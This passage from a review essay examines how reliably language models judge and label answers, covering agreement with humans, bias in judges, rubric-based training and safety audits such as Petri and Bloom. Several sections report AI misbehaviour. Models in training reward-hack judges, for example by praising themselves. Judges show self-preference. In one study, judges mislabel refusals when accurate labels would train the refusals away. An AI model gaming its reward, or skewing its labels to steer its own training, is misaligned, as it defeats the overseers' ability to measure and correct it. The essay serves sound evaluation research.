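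A checklist is more precise, and it makes it easy to see whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In Zhu's test with science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. It over-coded, so weak answers would pass too often. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might remove many of them.

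### Agreement across 21 judges

The largest test so far, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), covers about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs with labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows six of the judges.

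| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 |

On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, a gap of 37 points. Chance explains only about 15 of those points, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement among three balanced verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and with three it would give 0.78.

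Ties probably explain the other 22. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose people prefer one answer in 800 of 1,000 pairs and call the other 200 ties. Suppose also that a judge never declares a tie and matches people on 680 of the 800. Its agreement is 85% without the ties and 68% on all 1,000 pairs. Chance agreement on all the pairs would be 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47. Older results from Zheng and colleagues fit this explanation. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. With their chance level of one in three, 66% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.49.

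How much the ties matter depends on how the judge is used. Where people see no difference between two answers, the judge's choices mostly cancel out over many pairs if it picks winners at random, but not if it always picks the longer answer or the one from a particular company.

A kappa of 0.48 is also about as high as the agreement between people. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed on 63% of first-turn answers when ties counted, a kappa of about 0.45. This may be why the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench, where their kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, their kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could get one that often misses factual or mathematical errors.

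Language models have become much better at judging answers to questions that have a correct answer. In *JudgeBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, a judge based on GPT-4o scored 57%, little better than guessing. On the same benchmark, Norman and colleagues got 67% from GPT-4o with a different prompt, and 96% from the two best models of early 2026. They turned off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so some models may do better in normal use.

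### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. A developer can test for it without labels by showing the judge the same two answers in reverse order. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench pairs. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdicts on 19% of pairs on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench.

Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal position bias. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict in over 99% of repeated runs, yet their position bias scores were 19 and 12.5 points. Norman and colleagues define this score as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 50%, so 19 points would mean that Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. But Qwen changed its preferred answer on 19% of pairs when their order was swapped. In the other 81%, each position won once, so one position's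 share could be at most 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.19 = 59.5%. The reported score is probably the gap between the two positions' shares, which would still be a serious bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This prevents position from deciding the result, but it discards many verdicts if the judge is weak. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older families of open models reversed on 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

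The evidence on length is less consistent. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that length bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn that they used only one rubric. A near-zero correlation also doesn't rule out an effect of padding. If the longer answers in a sample are slightly worse, a judge's preferences for length and quality could cancel out.

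Adding text to an answer is a more direct test of length bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a harmless stock passage to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for the very small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a stronger link between length and rank when eight recent models ranked answers to doctors' clinical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places out of eight, after allowing for which model wrote it. Some of the longer answers may have deserved the higher rank because they were more complete, but developers still have reason to test their own judge by padding answers.

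### Changes in meaning

Tests of position and length check that a judge's scores stay the same when only the order or length of the answers changes. A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass them all. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested whether judges' assessments change when they should. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence, and the researchers edited the claims in three ways. These examples are adapted from theirs.

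| Version | Sentence | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The method may improve performance in this basin | – |
| Harmless edit | In this basin, the method may improve performance | No |
| Wider scope | The method may improve performance in all basins | Yes |
| Stronger claim | The method substantially improves performance in this basin | Yes |

Three people checked whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that did and 96 that didn't. Seven judges then gave graded scores, and for each judge the researchers chose a cut-off at which its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the edits that didn't strengthen the claim.

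On average, the judges correctly kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of edits that altered the meaning. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the meaningful changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. All seven detected edits that widened the scope more often (38% on average) than edits that strengthened the wording (26%). They missed nearly four in five edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

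The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-off, since one that allowed more false alarms would let the judges detect more of the real changes. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. But the test shows that passing the standard bias checks is weak evidence that a judge responds to the content of an answer.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a similar gap with exact duplicates. Given two identical answers, Qwen2.5-32B correctly declared a tie in all 102 cases, under both a neutral and a strict prompt. When one answer was better, it picked that answer 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and 59% with the strict one. In a larger test, another model passed the researchers' threshold overall but chose the correct answer in only 58 of 154 cases about following precise instructions.

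High agreement with a benchmark can hide such weaknesses if the labels are easy to guess from the answers' appearance. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and formatting, with no access to what the answers meant. The predictors matched 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench, excluding ties, which makes a judge's 85% look less impressive. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer was right 60% of the time. The benchmark's designers had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers and ended up rewarding shorter ones.

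### Replacing the judge

Developers often switch to a newer judge. If a chatbot's score then rises, the chatbot may have improved or the new judge may be more generous. Yang, Hou and Yang tested two series of upgrades on data with human labels: four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a statistically reliable gain, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. That step raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and no judge was the best on every dataset.

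Two judges can have similar accuracy and still give different results. If each is right on 85% of pairs but they make different mistakes, they can give opposite verdicts on up to 30%. One might favour formal answers and the other friendly ones, so switching judges could change a chatbot's ranking even though neither judge is more accurate. A developer can check for this by having both judges assess the same stored answers, as a coding team does when it recodes a fixed sample after changing models.

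### Juries of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models instead of a single judge. As with panels of model coders, the panel's value depends on whether its members make unrelated mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang first tested juries made of repeated answers from one model and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

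The value of extra votes falls quickly as this correlation rises. For K votes with a correlation of ρ, the average vote is about as stable as

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.7 about 1.3. A developer who paid for five verdicts from Qwen3 would get almost nothing for the last four.

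Juries of models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites broader evidence of correlated errors from Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across providers. A mixed jury can still reduce the effect of one model's peculiarities, but its unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

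The choice of panel members can also change the result. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that weighted each model family equally.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's answers higher than they deserve. A high win rate doesn't prove self-preference, because the model's answers may be better. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 clinical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The first two columns are derived from the study's published averages.

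| Author of the answers | Place from the other seven judges | Place from the author as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.67 | 1.73 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.65 | 1.43 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.08 | 2.84 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.01 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.61 | 5.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.70 | 4.02 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.47 | 3.82 | 0.65 |
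| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.03 | 6.71 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The usual precautions of providing a rubric and hiding the authors' names made little difference. The average gap was 1.26 places when the judges had no rubric, and showing them the names reduced it from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was about half as large.

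The differences in the table don't allow a fair ranking of the judges. The other judges placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could hardly have raised them by more than one place, and it raised them by nearly that much. Noise may explain the small effects for the two Qwen models. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, well above the seventh place that the other judges gave Qwen 3.8 27B's answers. Random ranking would have pushed the strong answers from Opus and Terra down, so noise can't explain their results.

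A small part of the average effect comes from the method. When the other seven judges move their own answers up, they push the author's answer down, which widens the gap between their rankings of it and the author's own. If all the judges behave alike, this accounts for about 0.15 of the 1.22 places.

The study also can't show which judge was right. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it and give a high rating to an answer that does the same. If that treatment is in fact the best, the model is a better judge than the other seven on that question. Ansari and colleagues plan to compare the rankings with those of physicians but have not finished that review.

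In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise another objection. Earlier studies often counted how frequently a judge chose its own answer when that answer was worse, but judges tend to find these questions hard and may be unable to tell which answer is better. As a control, the researchers replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally poor answer and measured how often the judge chose that one.

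On multiple-choice questions it had got wrong, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answer an average 62% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the 19-point difference could count as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the original self-preference effect remained after this adjustment. In some tests, the judges favoured other models' poor answers over their own.

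This is good evidence that the earlier figures were far too high, but 10.4% isn't a safe estimate for today's judges. The models tested were mostly small or old, and on the multiple-choice questions the remaining effect grew with model size, from 3 points for Qwen 2.5 3B to 19 points for the 72B version. The objection also applies less to Ansari and colleagues' results, since confusion alone would not have made strong models rank their own answers even higher.

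Judges can also favour answers from other models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested eight open models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, and no model judged its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. A cruder method, which compared each judge's support for different families, made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen had written the best answers and Yi the worst. When different judges were compared on the same answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

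Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61% in the statistical model. This is only an association, but familiar wording would explain why hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does so little. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes a related "paradigm bias", in which a judge favours or marks down answers from models that generate text in the same way as it does.

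A developer can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by choosing a judge from a model family that is not in the comparison. If that isn't possible, the developer can have several outside judges rank the same answers to see how much the rankings depend on the choice of judge.

### How judging differs from coding

When a model judges two answers, a developer can swap them to test whether their order affects its judgment, without any human labels. This test isn't possible when a model codes a single excerpt. The nearest equivalent is to reverse the order of the codebook's entries, as He, Brandt and colleagues did.

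Some judging tasks also have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A judge that prefers a wrong proof has made an error, whereas a disagreement over the code for mistrust of doctors may arise because the person who wrote the reference label was too cautious. But developers can often check mathematics and programs with software, and they need judges most for advice, essays and conversation, which have no such check. A score of 96% on JudgeBench is only indirect evidence of how well a model judges these.

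The relationship between the judge and the author has no close parallel in most interview coding, where the speakers are people. Self-preference resembles the dialect errors that Törnberg found, since both depend on who wrote the text. However, a developer comparing chatbots wants to measure the difference between authors, so the judge's bias directly affects the result, and adding more questions won't remove it. Coding can have the same problem when a model wrote the texts, as with the synthetic posts in Haman's benchmark.

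## Model-made labels in alignment training and safety evaluation

Developers use model-made labels both to train chatbots and to test whether they behave safely. Much of the research on coding applies to these labels, but training can also make a model judge's errors more common over time. If the judge approves a bad answer and a developer trains a chatbot on that label, the chatbot becomes more likely to write similar answers, whereas miscoding an interview doesn't change the interview.

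### Preference labels and rubric rewards

Preference labels originally came from people who compared two answers. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI used a model for part of this work, and the model compared answers using a short list of written principles. Developers typically train a reward model on such labels and use its scores to train the chatbot.

The closest check against human judgment is the test by Norman and colleagues, in which the best model judges matched people's preferences on about 85% of pairs, excluding ties. No comparable figure seems to be public for the labels used to develop any current commercial chatbot.

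Even a high figure wouldn't show what the labels mean. In the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded, 49% of people wanted an AI system to be truthful. Some meant it should cite sources, some that it should rely on experts, and some that it should give unpopular views. A label that records only the winning answer can't show which of these mattered.

Rubrics make the criteria more explicit. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) as a set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Criteria carry positive points for things an answer should do and negative points for things it shouldn't. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one.

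Researchers now use scores from rubrics of this kind as training rewards. The model in training writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each answer against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the judge decides that an answer meets the first two, the reward is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

HealthBench has unusually thorough human validation. Physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether answers met 34 common criteria. Researchers compare graders with the physicians using macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. The table combines the original result, as reported in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), with later checks from *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

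| Grader | Macro-F1 with physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the original grader | 0.709 | About the same |
| Gemma 4 31B, in *MeditronFO* | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| English-language graders in *JHealthBench-L*, 52 cases | 0.667–0.674 | 0.728 |

The graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, but physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because an answer that splits physicians looks borderline by definition, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers allowed for this.

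Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that a clearer codebook raised agreement among coders. Better-written test cases might also reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Safety labels

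Developers can use a model's safety labels to remove harmful text from training data or to train a smaller classifier that screens what users write. Few developers of current filters or classifiers seem to have published how closely their model-made training labels match human ones.

Safety benchmarks give some indication of how well models do this labelling. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge and six people decided whether 90 chatbot responses showed a given undesirable behaviour. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and a person, and 0.76 between two people. For *SciIntBench* (2026), which tested whether models comply with research integrity norms, three people labelled 997 responses, with pairwise kappa of 0.85 to 0.89. Agreement was lowest on covertly framed requests, both among the people and between people and model judges. A safety filter has to handle exactly these requests, so an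 average over all requests may make it look better than it is.

Labels used to filter training data also need to be equally accurate for different groups of writers. A developer who filtered with toxicity labels like those in Törnberg's dialect experiment would remove more text in African American Vernacular English. Törnberg did not train a model on the labels, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

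### Petri and Bloom

An alignment audit tests a model for behaviours such as deception. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates this with two other models. An auditor model plays the user in an invented scenario and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript. The judge's scores also determine which transcripts people read, because Petri surfaces the most concerning ones. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops it.

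Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts for each model tested. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every transcript. Anthropic doesn't report how closely these judges matched people. It advises readers to compare models' scores rather than treat them as absolute rates, because the rates depend on how many scenarios invite a behaviour. That advice is sensible, but comparisons can also mislead if a judge is more lenient towards models from its own family, and the companies behind all three judges had models in the test.

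Bloom, a related tool, measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs. To compare model scores with human judgement, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and then had 11 models score them from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's prompts using these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two models do best.

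A rank correlation also can't show whether a judge is too strict. Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7. If a judge scored every transcript two points higher than people did, its rank correlation would be nearly perfect, but that share would include transcripts that people scored 5 or 6. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately. Opus and the human raters agreed most often at the low and high ends, and their few large disagreements showed no systematic pattern.

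They also tested Bloom on models with a known difference in behaviour. They instructed ten versions of Claude to show one odd habit each, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was told to promote itself, which the ordinary model turned out to do about as often. This is better evidence of validity than agreement alone, although an instructed habit may be easier to spot than a tendency that arose in training.

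### How training makes a judge's errors grow

When a language model judges a chatbot's answers during training, the chatbot adapts to the judge, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. Interview speakers can't adapt to a model that codes their words, so the model's bias doesn't grow as a team codes more interviews.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, 5% are persuasive but bad, and 45% are plainly bad. A judge passes 90% of the good answers, 95% of the persuasive bad ones and 5% of the plainly bad ones. It is right on 88% of answers:

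0.50 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.88

Suppose that each round of training keeps each kind of answer in proportion to its pass rate. After one round, the three kinds have weights of 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.52 gives the new shares, and the same calculation applies to each later round.

| Rounds | Good | Persuasive but bad | Plainly bad | Judge passes | Judge is right |
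|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 52% | 88% |
| 1 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 87% | 82% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% | Almost 0% | 91% | 78% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 93% | 39% |

The early rounds help a lot because the judge recognises plainly bad answers. Once those are gone, the main remaining difference is that persuasive bad answers pass slightly more often than good ones. The pass rate then keeps rising while the answers get worse, so a developer who watched only the judge's scores would think the answers were steadily improving.

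The judge's initial overall accuracy is a poor guide to this outcome. If the judge passed 85% of the persuasive bad answers instead of 95%, its initial accuracy would rise by only about half a percentage point, to 88.5%. But the persuasive bad answers would pass less often than good ones and would make up less than 1% of answers after fifty rounds. A test on 200 answers would include only about ten persuasive bad ones, too few to reliably distinguish a judge that passes 85% of them from one that passes 95%.

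In real training, a chatbot can go beyond its existing kinds of answer and develop new ones that the judge rates highly, which could make the problem worse. But developers usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, which limits the damage.

### Training against imperfect judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see whether a model would learn to exploit them during training. A model scored each answer against a rubric, and the researchers then added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on two kinds of task with four different bonuses.

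The model exploited the bonus during training in six of the eight settings. The table shows the training step at which this began and the model's later score on a related test.

| Bonus for | Start, instruction tasks | IFBench score | Start, health tasks | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| Nothing | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
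| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |
| A fixed format | 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | – |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | – | 68 | 43.2 |

Whenever the model exploited a bonus, it ended up worse than a model trained without one. On the instruction tasks, and for self-praise on the health tasks, it also ended up worse than before training. The bonus was large, since an answer needed a score of only a little over 0.5 to count as successful, so a subtler bias might do less harm. But Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the model still found the same features first.

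Models learned to exploit a feature sooner if it was common in successful answers at the start of training. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and models took over 450 steps to learn to exploit it. There were only six runs, but the result suggests that a short trial run could miss a serious weakness in a judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges' natural errors instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results.

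At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's new credits for meeting criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on the medical questions and 19–28% on the science questions.

The judge's random errors may explain part of the rise. As real improvement slows, the chatbot deserves fewer new credits, so these errors make up a larger share of them even if the chatbot exploits nothing. The HealthBench scores are stronger evidence of exploitation. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 and had lost a quarter of its gain by the end, although the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when it finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and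 colleagues trained each combination only once, but larger Qwen models showed the same growth in wrong credits.

### Errors that the rubric doesn't cover

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

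The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly list things to include. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including facts, disclaimers or formatting, and less than 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. A chatbot can earn most of the points by writing more, and the trained model's answers became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and no person confirmed that the answers were worse overall. A patient might value completeness more than the panel did, but probably not if it came with more errors.

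Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took health answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one mistake into each, such as a wrong dose. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the mistake would change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common outcome was that both versions got the same score. This happened in one example where the mistake was a hundredfold overdose.

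On HealthBench, the original answer ranked above the altered version only 60% of the time, counting ties as half. Rubrics detected errors mainly when a criterion mentioned the changed fact. Physicians can anticipate that an answer might wrongly tell a patient with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every possible wrong dose.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, a panel of expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential. The result therefore shows where the model's judgments differed from the rubric writers' weights, and some of those writers may have had good reasons for their choices.

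### What carries over from research on coding

Model coders often over-code, and there is direct evidence that judges also over-credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges' decisions with the majority vote of their panel on answers from the untrained model. The table shows wrong decisions as a share of all decisions.

| Judge | Medical, wrongly credited | Medical, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly rejected |
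|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

As with rare codes, part of the imbalance arises because the untrained model met only about 30% of the criteria, which gave a judge more than twice as many chances to wrongly credit a criterion as to wrongly reject one. This could explain GPT-4o-mini's result on the medical questions but not Qwen's.

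Model judges don't all err in the same direction. For all 11 models tested in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 credited fewer criteria than a judge fitted to physicians' decisions. Strictness can also harm training, because a chatbot learns to avoid good answers that the judge wrongly rejects. A developer therefore has to measure whether each judge is too strict or too lenient.

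Different model judges can make similar kinds of errors in this setting too. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that only implied what the criterion required, and 29% to answers that were on topic but made a different claim. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions behind these categories, which may have made the two judges look more alike. Similar kinds of mistakes also don't prove that both judges fail on the same answers.

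In the planted-bias experiment, the Qwen model that had learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a separate model compares answers. The model trained without a bonus scored 8.5, even though it was much better at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favored the self-praising model's habits.

Some safety studies would miss such errors because they check one model only against another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score models' alignment and validated it by comparing its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on 100 completions. In *SciIntBench*, two model judges agreed with each other more closely (kappa 0.94) than any two people did, but shared mistakes could also produce high agreement.

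Replacing a judge can change results as much as replacing a model coder. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 4 31B match physicians about equally well in the HealthBench table. But when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the hard subset. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a similar result from WellnessBench, where changing the judge shifted pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models.

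According to *When Rubrics Backfire*, rubric edits that pass standard validation can still shift a judge's preferences, and models trained on the judge's labels can take on the shift.

People's deference to the judge is the least tested. No experiment seems to have measured how much people who review safety audits defer to a judge's verdict. Some validation studies guard against it. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), for example, people marked 450 answers to data-analysis questions without seeing the judge's decisions or reasons. They disagreed with the judge on 31 answers, 22 that it had wrongly passed and 9 that it had wrongly failed. For *ATOD* (2026), one author reviewed 2,880 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% overall, but only 82% on the most subjective measure. *ATOD* describes this review as only an initial check.

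In an audit like Petri's, the greater risk may be that nobody reads the transcripts in which the judge missed something. If people read only the 50 worst-scoring transcripts out of 1,000, they won't see deception that the judge missed in the rest. If 3% of the remaining transcripts contain deception, a random sample of 100 of those has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should read the sample before they see the scores. Labels from a random sample would also let the developer correct the audit's percentages as they would a survey's.

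Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that some Claude judges changed a label according to how they were told training would use it, a problem with no clear parallel in the coding studies. The transcripts showed a model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds, and the judges often mislabelled the refusal when an accurate label would have trained such behaviour away. Stricter definitions and an option to decline reduced the problem but did not remove it. Models from other companies changed labels in this way much less, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers had chosen cases in which Claude models tend to see a moral issue.

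This error depends on the label's purpose, so an ordinary validation test could miss it. If a developer tests a judge in a neutral setting and then tells it that its labels will train a new model, the judge is no longer working under the conditions that were tested. A better test would use the same wording as the training pipeline.

### How far developers can limit the effect

Where software can check the answers, developers can train a chatbot without a model judge. Mahmoud and colleagues describe such training as highly effective. The chatbot can still exploit the checks, since a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

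Some claims within a longer answer can still be checked. Farrow and colleagues searched for evidence on individual claims in 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score. The search identified about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody had verified which of those claims were wrong. Using such a check as a training reward might teach a chatbot to avoid true statements that are hard to look up.

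Better judges clearly help. Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the training judge cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on the science ones, but it also cost substantially more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes using several judges during training and making their disagreement part of the reward. This can't penalise an answer that all the judges wrongly rate highly.

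Developers can also watch for exploitation and stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues let the chatbot write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. When this likelihood stopped rising, the chatbot was no longer learning to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while GPT-4o-mini's scores did not show when to stop. The measure would help little if the rubric itself had a gap, because it tracks only how well the chatbot has learned to follow the rubric.

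Wang and colleagues instead gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the planted bias. The agent detected exploitation in all six runs, while simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed it in three.

Fresh human labels are the most direct way to find out whether the answers have got worse. In the invented example, the judge would always be right on 88% of the original test set. If people labelled 200 new answers after ten rounds, they would find about 29 persuasive bad ones and see that the judge was now right on only 78%. If the developer then used these labels to lower the judge's pass rate for persuasive bad answers from 95% to 85%, such answers would fall from 15% of the total to under 2% by round fifty, instead of rising to 60%.

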